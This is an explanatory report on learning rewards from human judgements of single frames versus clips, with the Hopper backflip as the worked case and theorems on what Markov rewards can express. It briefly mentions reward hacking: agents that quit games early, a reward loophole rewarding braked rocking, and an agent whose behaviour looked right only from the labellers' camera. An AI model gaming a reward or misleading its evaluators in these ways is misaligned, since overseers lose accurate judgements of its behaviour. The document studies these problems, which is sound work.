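# Reward learning from single states and from trajectory segments: which tasks a per-frame signal can specify

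## States, trajectories and how a reward is learned from people

Reward learning methods train a machine to do a task that nobody has managed to write down as a formula. People judge samples of the machine's behaviour, a program fits a scoring function to their judgements, and the machine then practises until its behaviour scores well. The samples can be single moments, such as one camera image of a robot arm, or stretches of behaviour, such as a two-second video. A common view is that this choice limits which tasks people can teach. On that view, judgements of single moments are enough to teach "the cup is on the table" but not a backflip, which depends on the motion. Testing this requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

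### Reinforcement learning in brief

Suppose a robot arm has to push a mug onto a coaster. At each time step, the program that controls the arm (the agent) receives some information about the table and sends a command to the motors, and the table changes. The state is everything about the environment at that time step that affects what happens next. In this example, it includes where the mug, the coaster and the arm are and how each is moving. An observation is what a sensor, a scoring program or a person receives at that time step, and it may leave out part of the state. A frame, or single still image, shows positions but not motion. A photograph of the mug half on the coaster looks the same whether the mug is arriving, leaving or at rest.

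The action is the motor command. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt, and a segment, or clip, is a short stretch of a trajectory.

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists its parts: the possible states and actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to each next state, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor. The process is called Markov because the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action. Similarly, a Markov reward depends only on the current state, or only on the current state, the action and the next state. For the mug, a natural reward is 1 at every step where the mug stands on the coaster and 0 at every other step.

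The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards discounted:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. If an attempt lasts four steps and the mug is on the coaster for the last two, the rewards are 0, 0, 1, 1. The return is 2 without discounting and about 1.54 with γ = 0.9. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and training looks for a policy with a high expected return.

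The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward under a given policy. A state's value can easily differ from its reward. At the second step of the attempt above, with the mug a centimetre short of the coaster and the arm pushing the right way, the reward is 0 but the value is 1.71 (at γ = 0.9, if the push never fails). Someone who calls that moment "good" could mean either its reward or its value.

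### Why the reward comes from people

A laboratory with a position sensor can program the mug reward in one line of code. Most tasks that people want done are harder to specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the designer would have to compute success from the robot's own sensors. A rough formula tends to produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but isn't what the designer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Kaufmann and colleagues cite agents that accumulated intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

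Demonstrations are one way around the problem, but they need a person who can perform the task, and few people can control a simulated body with many joints and a non-human shape. Judging behaviour is easier because the person only has to recognise when it is good. But an agent may need thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to judge in full. Instead, a person judges a small sample, and a reward model, usually a neural network, learns to predict those judgements and supplies the reward for the rest. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

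### Forms of judgement

Most kinds of feedback can be sorted by two properties from Kaufmann and colleagues' scheme, granularity and arity. Granularity is how much behaviour the person judges at once, from a single step to a whole run. Arity is how many items the person judges together, which is one for a label or a score and two or more for a comparison. Four forms of feedback matter most here.

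| Form | A question about the mug | What the person judges |
|---|---|---|
| Success label | Is the mug on the coaster here? | One state |
| Numerical score | How good is this, from −1 to +1? | One state, one action or one clip |
| Comparison of states | Which of these two moments is better? | Two states |
| Comparison of clips | Which of these two videos is better? | Two segments |

A per-frame signal is a label, score or comparison that applies to single time steps, each judged without its past or future. Trajectory-level feedback consists of the same kinds of judgement applied to a segment or a whole run.

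Feedback on single steps makes credit assignment easy, because the learner knows which step was judged, but giving it is tedious and the person has little context. Feedback on longer stretches of behaviour gives the person that context, but the learner has to work out which part mattered. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) adds that for a simulated robot with an unfamiliar body, it can be hard to tell whether a single action in a single state is good, whereas the outcome of a longer stretch is easy to see.

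The choice between scores and comparisons is a separate matter. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially in the robotics tasks. But a single comparison provides little information.

Some methods fall between judging single states and judging trajectory segments. In TAMER, a framework that Zhang and colleagues describe, a trainer watches the agent live and marks its actions as negative, neutral or positive. Each mark applies to one action in one state, but the trainer has seen everything that led up to it. In reward sketching, a person watches a recording and draws a curve of how well things are going at each time step. The curve also gives a value for each step, and the person can take the earlier steps into account when drawing it.

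### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

The standard procedure for clips comes from Christiano and colleagues, who ran three processes at the same time. The agent acts and trains on the reward model's current output. A program picks pairs of segments from the agent's runs and shows them to a person as clips one to two seconds long. The reward model trains on all the answers collected so far.

The reward model r takes one observation and one action and outputs one number. A segment's score is the sum of the numbers for its steps, which makes this an additive reward model:

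S(A) = r(o₁, a₁) + r(o₂, a₂) + … + r(oₖ, aₖ)

The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by pairwise contests, then converts two scores into the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B:

P(A over B) = exp S(A) / (exp S(A) + exp S(B))

Only the gap between the scores matters, as with Elo ratings in chess. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a clear preference is −ln of the probability that the model assigned to the person's answer. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the program discards pairs that the person cannot compare.

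A person compares two three-step clips of the mug. In clip A the mug slides towards the coaster, and a half-trained reward model gives the steps 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, for a total of 1.6. In clip B the arm nudges the mug away, and the steps get 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, for a total of 0.6. Since exp(1.6) ≈ 4.95 and exp(0.6) ≈ 1.82, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is 4.95 / (4.95 + 1.82) ≈ 0.73. If the person picks A, the loss is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If the person picks B, the loss is −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31, and the model needs a larger correction.

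Suppose the person picks A. The slope of the loss has the same size, 0.27, for all six step rewards, so training pushes the rewards for A's three steps up and those for B's three steps down by equal amounts. If the six rewards could change independently and each moved by half that slope, about 0.13, the predicted probability for A would rise to 0.86. In a network, the rewards share weights, so the changes are less even. The person's answer does not single out the moment when the mug touched the coaster. The model can find that moment only because similar moments recur in clips that people prefer.

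Christiano and colleagues modified this method in practice by averaging several reward models and assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. That assumption would change the 0.73 above to 0.71, and it keeps any prediction from exceeding 0.95. They also rescaled the rewards, because comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step of two equally long clips doesn't change any prediction.

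Summing rewards over steps is a separate assumption that the Bradley-Terry model does not need. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of feedback, from comparisons to switching a robot off, as a choice between options that each correspond to some trajectory. Their version of the formula uses a reward r(ξ) for a whole trajectory ξ, which need not break up into rewards for each step. Summing over steps lets an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm use the result, since such algorithms expect a reward at each step.

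Summing per-frame rewards also has a drawback, because without discounting the total does not depend on the order of the frames. If clip A is played backwards, the mug slides off the coaster. A reward model whose only input is the still image at each step must give the reversed clip the same total, 1.6, so it must predict a 50–50 split between the two versions however many people prefer the original. Including the mug's velocity in the observation solves the problem, because a mug moving towards the coaster and a mug moving away from it are then different inputs.

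Some judgements that seem to concern a whole segment can be expressed as a sum of per-step rewards. For a task in which a robot arm reaches for a target, Christiano and colleagues told their contractors that being near for a while and far for a while is worse than staying at an intermediate distance throughout. If one clip has distances of 0 and 2 and another has distances of 1 and 1, a per-step reward of minus the distance gives both clips a total of −2, so it doesn't capture the preference. A per-step reward of minus the squared distance gives −4 and −2, which correctly ranks the second clip higher.

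### The claim, and where "per-frame" can enter

This report tests the claim that feedback on single states can capture only a reward that depends on the current observation, so any task whose success depends on how events unfold needs feedback on trajectories. Part of this is almost self-evident, because if people judge each image on its own, their labels can vary only with the image and their own inconsistency, and a model fitted to those labels has no other information about the reward. How serious this limit is depends on how much the observation contains and what the task requires.

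Alex Turner made a strong version of the argument in the post *Against rewards over observations*. Suppose an idealised person, wise and with unlimited time, rates every image from an agent's camera. The ratings would still fail to specify what we want, because many situations produce the same image. An all-black picture could mean almost anything, and a picture of a disaster could be a perfect fake. A person who grades entire histories avoids this problem. Turner exempts fully observed environments, and also the method of Christiano and colleagues because people grade trajectories in it. Turner has since given up the idea that reward functions specify goals and now marks the post "No longer endorsed", but the observation that many situations share one image does not seem to depend on that idea.

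The exemption for clip comparisons seems too hasty, though, because it is based only on what the people saw. "Per-frame" can also describe what the reward model takes as input or what the task itself depends on.

A person judging an agent's behaviour may see one image, a clip or a complete run, and may see it from only one angle. Kaufmann and colleagues mention an agent that learned behaviour which looked right only from the labellers' camera position. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes addressing a similar problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could estimate depth. Longer clips would not necessarily have helped, because the missing information was spatial. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) treats the general case mathematically. When people see only part of what happens, their feedback sometimes still determines the return, given a correct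 model of what they believe about the rest. In other cases, several possible return functions fit the feedback, and the best policy for one of them can be arbitrarily bad under the true one.

Instructions also limit what human judges consider. Christiano and colleagues told contractors comparing clips of an agent's behaviour to decide only on what they saw in the clip and, in the Atari games, not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation.

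The reward model's input can contain less information than the judge sees, or more. In the simulated robotics tasks, the contractors watched video, while the reward model received the simulator's numerical description of the robot. The original reward functions penalised large torques (twisting forces at the joints), but the researchers removed that penalty because people can't see torques. For the Atari games, the reward model received the last four frames, enough to show which way a ball is moving. A reward model can also have memory. Christiano and colleagues note that a recurrent network could score the whole sequence of observations, and Kaufmann and colleagues point to later reward models that drop the Markov assumption.

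"The mug is on the coaster" depends only on position, so one good image is enough to judge it. "Push the mug without ever exceeding ten centimetres per second" depends on speed, which is part of the state but absent from a frame, so a Markov reward can express it but a reward over still images cannot. "Rinse the mug, then put it on the coaster" is history-dependent if a rinsed mug looks and behaves just like an unrinsed one, because the final state is then the same either way. State augmentation makes a reward for single steps sufficient again by adding one bit to the state that records whether the mug has been rinsed, provided that the source of the reward has access to the bit.

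Christiano and colleagues developed the best-known method for learning a reward from clips. On their robotics tasks, people compared clips lasting 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 time steps depending on the task. The reward model fitted to those comparisons took one observation and one action at a time. The agent trained on this per-step reward, so the simulated robot could learn what the judges liked about a backflip only through that reward.

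## The backflip worked through

The robot was the Hopper, a standard body for testing reinforcement learning. Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, the documentation page for the current version, describes a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a single foot. Three hinges join these parts, and at each time step the agent applies a torque between −1 and 1 at each hinge. The physics simulator MuJoCo then computes how the body moves over the next 0.008 seconds.

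The agent receives 11 numbers per step. Five are positions: the torso's height and angle, and the angles of the three joints. The other six are speeds, one for each of those five quantities and one for the torso's horizontal movement.

The Hopper's usual task is to hop to the right. Its built-in reward is for staying upright and moving forwards, which doesn't help it learn a backflip, and by default a run ends once the torso tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Training a backflip requires switching that rule off. Christiano and colleagues removed such early endings from their robotics tasks too, but they did so because stopping a run when the robot falls gives the agent information about the task that doesn't come from the human judge.

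### The 2017 experiment

For the backflip, the researchers judged the clips themselves instead of using contractors. They answered about 900 comparisons in less than an hour, or under four seconds each, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI. At 1.5 seconds per clip, 900 pairs make 45 minutes of footage, about 1% of what the robot did. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's account of the joint project, gives a lower figure of around 0.1% for the method in general. Roughly a quarter of the comparisons came from the start, when the robot was still moving at random.

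The trained robot flips backwards, lands upright and does it again. The evidence is a video, because there was no agreed formula for scoring a backflip.

The reward model averaged three small networks, each with two layers of 64 units. Each network took as input the 11 observation numbers and three torques from a single time step, so the model could represent what the judges liked about a clip only as a function of those 14 numbers.

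That function is hard to work out from a trained network. But OpenAI also published a human-readable reward for the backflip, and it uses the same 14 inputs.

### The reward that OpenAI wrote by hand

OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing this function as a comparison. It did produce a backflip, though they found the result "a lot less elegant" than the one learned from human judgements. In ordinary notation it is

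reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × vel_act + 0.05 × backslide)

The first four lines of the code define the quantities used in the rest of it. ob is the list of observations and a is the list of torques, both numbered from zero.

| Ingredient | Definition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| backroll | −ob[7] | Speed at which the torso turns backwards |
| height | ob[0] | Height of the torso |
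| vel_act | a[0]·ob[8] + a[1]·ob[9] + a[2]·ob[10] | Power that the motors put into the joints |
| backslide | −ob[5] | Speed at which the torso travels backwards |

According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, ob[0] is the torso's height, ob[5] is its horizontal speed, ob[7] is its rotation speed, and ob[8] to ob[10] are the rotation speeds of the thigh, leg and foot joints.

The minus sign in backroll depends on which way the simulator measures rotation. *Mujoco* (2020), a set of notes on the simulator, reproduces the Hopper's model file, in which the torso turns about an axis that makes forward pitching positive. Backward rotation is therefore negative in ob[7], and the minus sign turns it into a positive reward.

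Height rewards turning while high up. The third ingredient, vel_act, multiplies each torque by the velocity of its joint, which gives mechanical power up to a constant factor. It is positive when the motors push the joints the way they are already moving and negative when they brake. OpenAI doesn't explain this term, but it plausibly serves to encourage a forceful take-off. The last ingredient adds a small bonus for drifting backwards during the roll.

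The final line multiplies backroll by everything else. A robot that isn't turning gets nothing, however high it jumps.

Suppose the torso is 1.25 metres up and turning backwards at 5 radians per second, with vel_act at 2 and backslide at 0.5. The bracket is 1 + 0.375 + 0.2 + 0.025 = 1.6, and the reward is 5 × 1.6 = 8.0. If the robot has the same pose and the same other terms but turns forwards at 5 radians per second, the reward is −8.0. (Playing a film of the first case backwards is slightly different, because the joint speeds and the horizontal speed also change sign. With the same torques, the bracket falls to 1.15 and the reward is −5.75.)

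The formula rewards flips without counting them, because rotation adds up. Rotation speed times the length of a step is the angle turned during that step, so if we ignore the bracket, the sum of backroll over a run is proportional to the total backward angle. A full turn is about 6.28 radians, and with steps of 0.008 seconds it adds 6.28 / 0.008 ≈ 785 to the total reward, whether the robot turns quickly or slowly. Rocking back by one radian and forward by one radian adds nothing overall. A sum of rewards for single instants can therefore capture how far the robot has turned since the start, even though that seems to be a fact about its history.

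The formula has no term for the landing either. But a robot lying on its back can't keep turning, so landing on the foot leads to more reward from the flips that follow.

The reward function has a loophole. Torques are limited to ±1 and the simulator clips speeds at ±10, so vel_act can range from −30 to 30. At a height of 1.25 metres with no horizontal movement, the bracket becomes negative once vel_act drops below −13.75. Rolling forwards while braking that hard earns a positive reward, because the formula multiplies two negative numbers.

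Access to speeds doesn't guarantee a sensible reward. In *Text2Reward* (2023), a language model wrote reward code for the Hopper's backflip without seeing any examples. The code had sufficient inputs, but its formula was wrong. Its main term is the absolute value of the foot joint's rotation speed, so it rewards rotation in either direction equally, and the foot joint can swing without the torso turning over. The code also penalises moving backwards, whereas OpenAI's version gives a small bonus for it.

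### What a reward on still images cannot express

A photograph of the Hopper in the worked example shows the torso's height of 1.25 metres, its angle, and the positions of the joints. The reward for the same photograph could be 8.0 or −8.0. A reward model that receives only the image must predict the same reward in both cases. If the two cases are equally common, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0.

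The undiscounted total reward doesn't depend on the order of the images, as with the mug clip played backwards. Any reward on single poses therefore gives the same total to a film of a backflip and to that film in reverse.

A backflip played in reverse is a fairly realistic front flip. While the robot is in the air, gravity is the only outside force on it, and any path under gravity is also possible in the opposite direction. The take-off and landing might look odd in reverse, but the robot could roughly reproduce the part in the air.

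Discounting breaks the tie by making early poses count more. A reward for leaning back would slightly favour a backflip, which passes through that pose near the start, over a front flip, which reaches it near the end. But leaning back without flipping would earn even more reward than the backflip.

This is an instance of a more general result. Suppose the robot repeats a cycle of n poses, p₁ to pₙ. Let f be any reward on poses, and let M be the highest score that f gives to any pose in the cycle. Every term in the cycle's total is at most M, so

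f(p₁) + f(p₂) + … + f(pₙ) ≤ n × M

The right-hand side is the total reward the robot would get by holding its best pose for n steps. The cycle can at most match that total, which happens when all its poses score the same. Discounting doesn't change this, because it gives corresponding terms on both sides the same weights.

For example, someone might score upright at 1, leaning back at 2, upside down at 5 and leaning forward at 2, reasoning that being upside down is the essence of a flip. One cycle through these four poses earns 10, while staying upside down for four steps earns 20.

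But the robot may not be able to stay in that pose. A Hopper upside down two metres above the floor will fall, so if f gives a high score only to that pose, the agent has to keep jumping and turning over to get the score again. A reward on still images can therefore sometimes produce a flip.

The direction of that flip would depend on the robot's body. In the model file that *Mujoco* reproduces, the foot extends 13 centimetres behind the ankle and 26 centimetres in front of it, and the knee bends only one way. One direction is probably easier than the other, and training would tend to find the easier one, so a person who wanted a backflip might get one by luck.

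The argument about cycles doesn't apply if "pose" means the simulator's position numbers instead of a picture. Debian's *MjHingeJoint.cs*, a file from MuJoCo's source code, reads the raw angle of a hinge "without normalization", meaning that the angle doesn't reset after a full turn. When the Hopper has done one backflip and is standing as before, ob[1], the torso angle, is about −6.28 instead of 0, so in these numbers the robot hasn't returned to its starting pose. A reward of −ob[1] therefore rewards turning backwards repeatedly without using any speeds, because the angle records past turns and a picture doesn't.

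### The same trick from a single video

In *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019) tested clip comparisons against two alternatives on this task. One agent trained on a hand-written backflip reward that they credit to the 2017 work, presumably the function above. The second learned from clip comparisons, with the goal of doing as many backflips as possible in eight seconds.

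The third agent learned from one eight-second video of a Hopper doing backflips. A person watched about 0.3 seconds of the video next to 0.3 seconds of the agent's behaviour and rated their similarity from 1 to 5. A network learned to predict that rating from a video frame together with the agent's observation and action at the matching time step. The agent used the predicted rating as its reward. For both kinds of human feedback, the researchers collected 200 labels on random behaviour and another 150 during training.

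| Method | Human labels | Highest score on the hand-written reward | Backflips in 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | None | 19,859.81 | 2 |
| Clip comparisons | 350 | 2,064.27 | 1 |
| Single video with similarity ratings | 350 | 3,365.18 | 2 |

This is modest evidence that the video helped. The flip counts come from the best-scoring behaviour under each method, and a difference of one flip could easily be due to chance. The agent that learned from comparisons received well under half as many judgements as the 900 used in 2017. The demonstration was also a recording of the first agent at its best, so the third agent, unlike the second, had a finished backflip to copy.

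The scores are also odd. Gandhi and colleagues say the hand-written reward rises with the number of flips, but two of their agents did two flips each and scored 19,860 and 3,365. With OpenAI's formula and steps of 0.008 seconds, two full turns at standing height earn about 2 × 785 × 1.375 ≈ 2,160 points before the motor and drift terms, which is the right order of magnitude for the two agents that people taught. Even if the formula's bracketed factor stayed at its maximum of about 5, two steady turns would earn only about 8,000 points.

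So the first agent probably got most of its score from something other than completed flips. It could have rocked back and forth, driving its joints hard on the backward swing and braking hard on the forward one, which would exploit the loophole in the bracket. Or the formula may have received torque commands beyond the ±1 limit. Either way, the score is a poor measure of backflips. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), in which people spent 30 minutes teaching the Hopper a backflip by ratings or comparisons, didn't use the built-in score for this task. The researchers generated videos of the robots that six participants had trained.

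All three rewards in the table apply to one time step at a time, so the table doesn't compare judging single moments with judging longer stretches. The single-frame test in the 2017 paper doesn't provide that comparison either, because it didn't include the backflip. But the video method uses a clock, which the earlier proofs leave out. It compares the agent at step 40 with frame 40 of the video, and at step 90 with frame 90, so the same pose can earn a high reward at one time and a low reward at another. With a clock, even a reward on poses alone could specify a backflip, because a front flip would go through the right poses at the wrong times.

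Gandhi and colleagues also used a six-second YouTube video of a person doing a backflip. After 365 ratings, the Hopper had learned to do a backflip from the video, despite having one leg and no arms.

### One turn or two

A reward on still images can't specify a backflip, but a per-step reward can if the state includes velocities, so the task doesn't need a reward with memory. The clips mattered because people were judging the robot by sight, and a still image of a half-turned robot doesn't show which way it is turning. Two images a known fraction of a second apart would show the direction, as would an arrow on a single image, though people might find either harder to judge than a video.

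A double backflip, with two rotations in each jump, may be harder to specify. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) argue that the reward must then depend on the number of rotations, so it can't be based on the current state and action alone. They used 300 human comparisons to train a reward model that also takes in the preceding steps, and the Hopper learned the double backflip with it. They report that an agent whose reward depended only on the current state and action failed to learn it. This report takes up half a sentence and gives no success rate, so it is weak evidence about what such a reward could do with more data or better training.

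The current state also contains more information about past rotations than their argument suggests. Suppose the robot is 0.8 metres above its take-off height and falling at 3 metres per second. Under normal gravity, it must have left the ground about 0.8 seconds ago, at about 5 metres per second. If it has been turning steadily at 10 radians per second, it has turned through about 8 radians, or 1.3 turns. The estimate is less accurate if the robot folds or stretches in flight, because that changes its rotation speed, but the state still gives some information about the number of turns.

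Clipping may be a more practical obstacle. The documented observation clips rotation speeds at 10 radians per second, and two turns at that speed take 1.26 seconds. A jump that lasts that long rises almost two metres. In a lower jump, the robot has to spin faster than this limit unless it does part of the turning on the ground, and a reward that uses the clipped value can't distinguish a spin that is fast enough from one that is too slow.

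However, in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) built an interface for comparing groups of clips at once and used it to teach the Hopper a double backflip from 1,032 preferences in 34 minutes. Their reward networks had two layers of 64 units, the same size as in 2017. If these networks also scored one step at a time, a double backflip doesn't require memory in the reward.

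"As many turns as possible" is easier to specify than "exactly two". OpenAI's formula gives about twice as much reward for two turns in a jump as for one, without counting turns, but it gives even more for three.

A clearer example of a task that needs memory would be "hop twice, then flip". The robot's height, angles and speeds can be exactly the same when it lands from the first hop as when it lands from the second, but it should flip only after the second.

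## Mathematical results on what a reward over single states can express

Theorems from 2021 onwards help identify tasks that a reward on the current state can't express, such as "hop twice, then flip", but the starting point is a positive result.

If an environment has finitely many states and the agent observes the state in full, a reward can single out any deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in a given state. The reward is 1 whenever the agent takes the action this policy would take, and 0 otherwise. Following the policy earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), or 20 with γ = 0.95. An agent that deviates loses reward it can't recover later, because the reward at each step is never more than 1. So the chosen policy is the only optimum, ignoring what it would do in states the agent never reaches.

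Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a similar construction to show exactly which sets of policies a reward can make optimal together. The set must consist of every policy that chooses from a fixed list of allowed actions in each state. A reward can therefore express "go north or east in every square" but not "always go in the same direction", because a policy that goes north in one square and east in the next combines two acceptable policies and would also be optimal. A reward also cannot make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimum, because always playing rock would be just as good.

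The positive result has limited practical use because writing this reward requires already knowing the right action in every state. People turn to reward learning mostly because they lack that knowledge.

### Rewards that ignore the action

The construction also requires a reward that depends on the action, and a label on a camera image usually can't. Suppose an agent must keep a lamp flashing, and at each step it can press the switch or leave it alone. A reward based only on whether the lamp is on or off fails for the same reason as a reward on the poses of a backflip, since staying in the higher-reward state yields at least as much as alternating between the two. A reward of 1 for pressing the switch solves the problem.

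State-only rewards also depend more on how the environment works. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that amounts to two rooms and two buttons. The task is to press button 1 in room 1 and button 2 in room 2. In one building, button 1 keeps the agent where it is and button 2 moves it to the other room, so an agent doing the task ends up in room 1 and stays there. The reward must therefore favour room 1. In a second building, the buttons' effects are swapped, so the agent ends up in room 2 and the reward must favour room 2. No single reward on rooms works in both buildings, but a reward for pressing the correct button in each room does.

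### The smallest impossible preference

Suppose a person wants a robot to leave a mug on whichever side of the table it found it. Call the left side A and the right side B, and consider runs of two steps. The person prefers AA to AB, and BB to BA. A reward r on single states would have to satisfy

AA over AB: r(A) + γr(A) > r(A) + γr(B), so r(A) > r(B)

BB over BA: r(B) + γr(B) > r(B) + γr(A), so r(B) > r(A)

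No pair of numbers does both. This holds for any discount factor above zero, including γ = 1 (no discounting). Adding a clock helped with the backflip video, but it doesn't help here. Even if the reward at the second step can differ from the reward at the first, the same contradiction appears in the second-step reward alone.

More data won't help either. If the reward is a function of single states, the Bradley-Terry probabilities for "AA over AB" and "BB over BA" always add up to 1. When people choose the original side 90% of the time in both comparisons, the best fit is therefore 50% for each, with r(A) = r(B), as if people had no preference about where the mug goes.

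Letting the reward depend on the previous state as well removes the problem. A reward of 1 when the mug is on the same side as it was one step earlier, and 0 otherwise, gives AA and BB one point and AB and BA none. This reward still counts as Markov, since a Markov reward may depend on a state and the one after it.

A reward on transitions can also fail when there is a delay between the starting state and the final one. Suppose the robot picks up the mug, wipes the table and puts the mug down, and let H be the state with the mug in its hand. The person now prefers AHA to AHB and BHB to BHA. The final step goes from H to A or from H to B whatever the starting side was, so the reward would need both r(H, A) > r(H, B) and r(H, B) > r(H, A), which is impossible. A memory of the last two states would fix this case but would fail if the wipe took longer. One extra bit recording the mug's original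 side works for any delay.

### Three meanings of "task"

Abel and colleagues generalised this kind of example. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through a Markov reward. Alice's task can take three forms:

- a set of acceptable policies, which should all score above the rest
- an ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
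- an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, which may also leave some pairs unranked

A reward expresses a task if the start-state values or trajectory returns it produces are consistent with that task. Abel and colleagues proved that each form of task includes some that no Markov reward can express, even if the reward depends on actions as well as states.

Their main counterexample has two states, visited one after the other, with the same two actions in each. Write 12 for the policy that takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. Alice accepts 12 and 21 but not 11 or 22, so the agent should use each action once. Let x₁ and x₂ be what the two actions earn in the first state, and y₁ and y₂ what they earn in the second, after discounting. Then

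(x₁ + y₂) + (x₂ + y₁) = (x₁ + y₁) + (x₂ + y₂)

The left side is the total for the two acceptable policies, and the right side is the total for the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the left side would have to be larger. The mug preference cannot be expressed for the same reason, with AA and BB on one side and AB and BA on the other.

In another of their examples, whether a reward can express the task depends on how strictly one reads "acceptable". Suppose Alice accepts every policy except 22. If all three acceptable policies must be exactly optimal, then 11 and 12 tie, so y₁ = y₂, and 11 and 21 tie, so x₁ = x₂, which means 22 ties with them as well. If the acceptable policies only have to beat the unacceptable one, a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 is enough. Without discounting, the four policies 11, 12, 21 and 22 score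 2, 1, 1 and 0. This reward rules out 22, but it also makes Bob prefer 11 to 12 and 21, which Alice didn't ask for.

### Testing whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also found an efficient way to check whether a reward can express a particular task in a known, finite environment. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards, weighted by how often the policy is expected to visit each state and take each action, with later visits discounted. Requiring one policy to beat another therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Their algorithm uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find rewards that satisfy all the inequalities with the largest possible margin ε. If this ε is above zero, the rewards express the task; otherwise, no reward can.

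For the two-step mug task without discounting, let d = r(A) − r(B). The program requires both d ≥ ε and −d ≥ ε. Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2ε, so the largest possible margin ε is zero and the task fails the test.

The program compares a set of acceptable policies only with the unacceptable policies that differ from one of them in a single state. This is enough because a series of single-state improvements can turn any unacceptable policy into an optimal one. If the optimal policy is acceptable, the series must pass through one of these neighbours.

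The method's running time is polynomial in the length of the task description, but the description may be very long. A complete ranking of the deterministic policies for 10 states and 4 actions has more than a million entries. The method also requires rewards that can take any value. Abel and colleagues proved that deciding whether some reward satisfies a list of policy comparisons is NP-hard if each state's reward must be 0 or 1, as it is with a success label on a single image, so nobody knows a fast method for the general case.

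In experiments, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of a small environment, which by default had four states, three actions and γ = 0.95. They varied six properties, including the number of states, the discount factor and how much the acceptable policies differed. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards failed to express some of the sets. Markov rewards could express more sets when the acceptable policies didn't have to be exactly tied, and fewer when those policies were very different.

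Under Skalse and Abate's condition, if the agent can end up in every state whatever it does, a reward can make exactly two deterministic policies optimal only if they differ in a single state. With four states and three actions, there are 81 deterministic policies. Each differs from 8 of the other 80 in a single state, so a random pair has a 10% chance of differing in only one state. With 10 states and 4 actions, the chance falls to about 0.003%.

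These numbers are good evidence that inexpressible tasks are mathematically common, but weak evidence about how often someone with a real robot will want one. People don't choose tasks at random, and a random pair of policies is usually an arbitrary list of actions with no purpose behind it.

Abel and colleagues tried their method on a more natural task in a grid of 4 by 3 squares, with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways. The two acceptable policies were very cautious. Under both, an agent next to the fire moved in a safe direction and relied on slipping to make progress. In 50 runs of 250 short episodes, an agent with the computed reward quickly learned one of these policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the agent settled on slightly different behaviour.

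### Trade-offs, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate studied three kinds of task that people might want, and they required a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just to identify the best one. They reason that training on a hard problem rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank mediocre policies correctly. This standard is demanding, but it suits learning from comparisons, where people mostly judge imperfect attempts.

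Multi-objective tasks combine several rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the combined ranking of policies only if that ranking is equivalent to ranking by a weighted sum of the rewards. Suppose two people share a cleaning robot and want to rank policies by the hours given to whoever gets fewer. A policy that gives each person four hours then ranks above one that gives either person ten and the other none. No weighted sum with positive weights produces this ranking, because ten hours for the person with the larger weight always count for more than four hours each. Except in degenerate cases, a single Markov reward also can't express minimum thresholds or strict priorities, such as putting safety first and using speed only as a tie-breaker.

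Risk-sensitive tasks have a similar problem. Most people would take a certain $900,000 over a 50% chance of $2,000,000, although the gamble is worth $1,000,000 on average. Economists model this by applying a function that rises more and more slowly, such as a square root, to the total. With a square root, the first unit of reward adds 1 and the second adds only √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41, so the value of each gain depends on earlier gains. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank every conceivable trajectory identically, and γ is at least 0.5, then one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. So no Markov reward has a return that is the square root of another's. They note an exception for environments where only one path leads to each state, because the state then determines the whole history.

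The last category, modal tasks, concerns what the agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". In any one known environment, an ordinary reward can express this by penalising every state from which there is no way back. But those states differ between environments, so no single reward works for every environment. Clips don't obviously solve this either, because a video of a robot walking through a door doesn't show whether the door would have opened from the other side.

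### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

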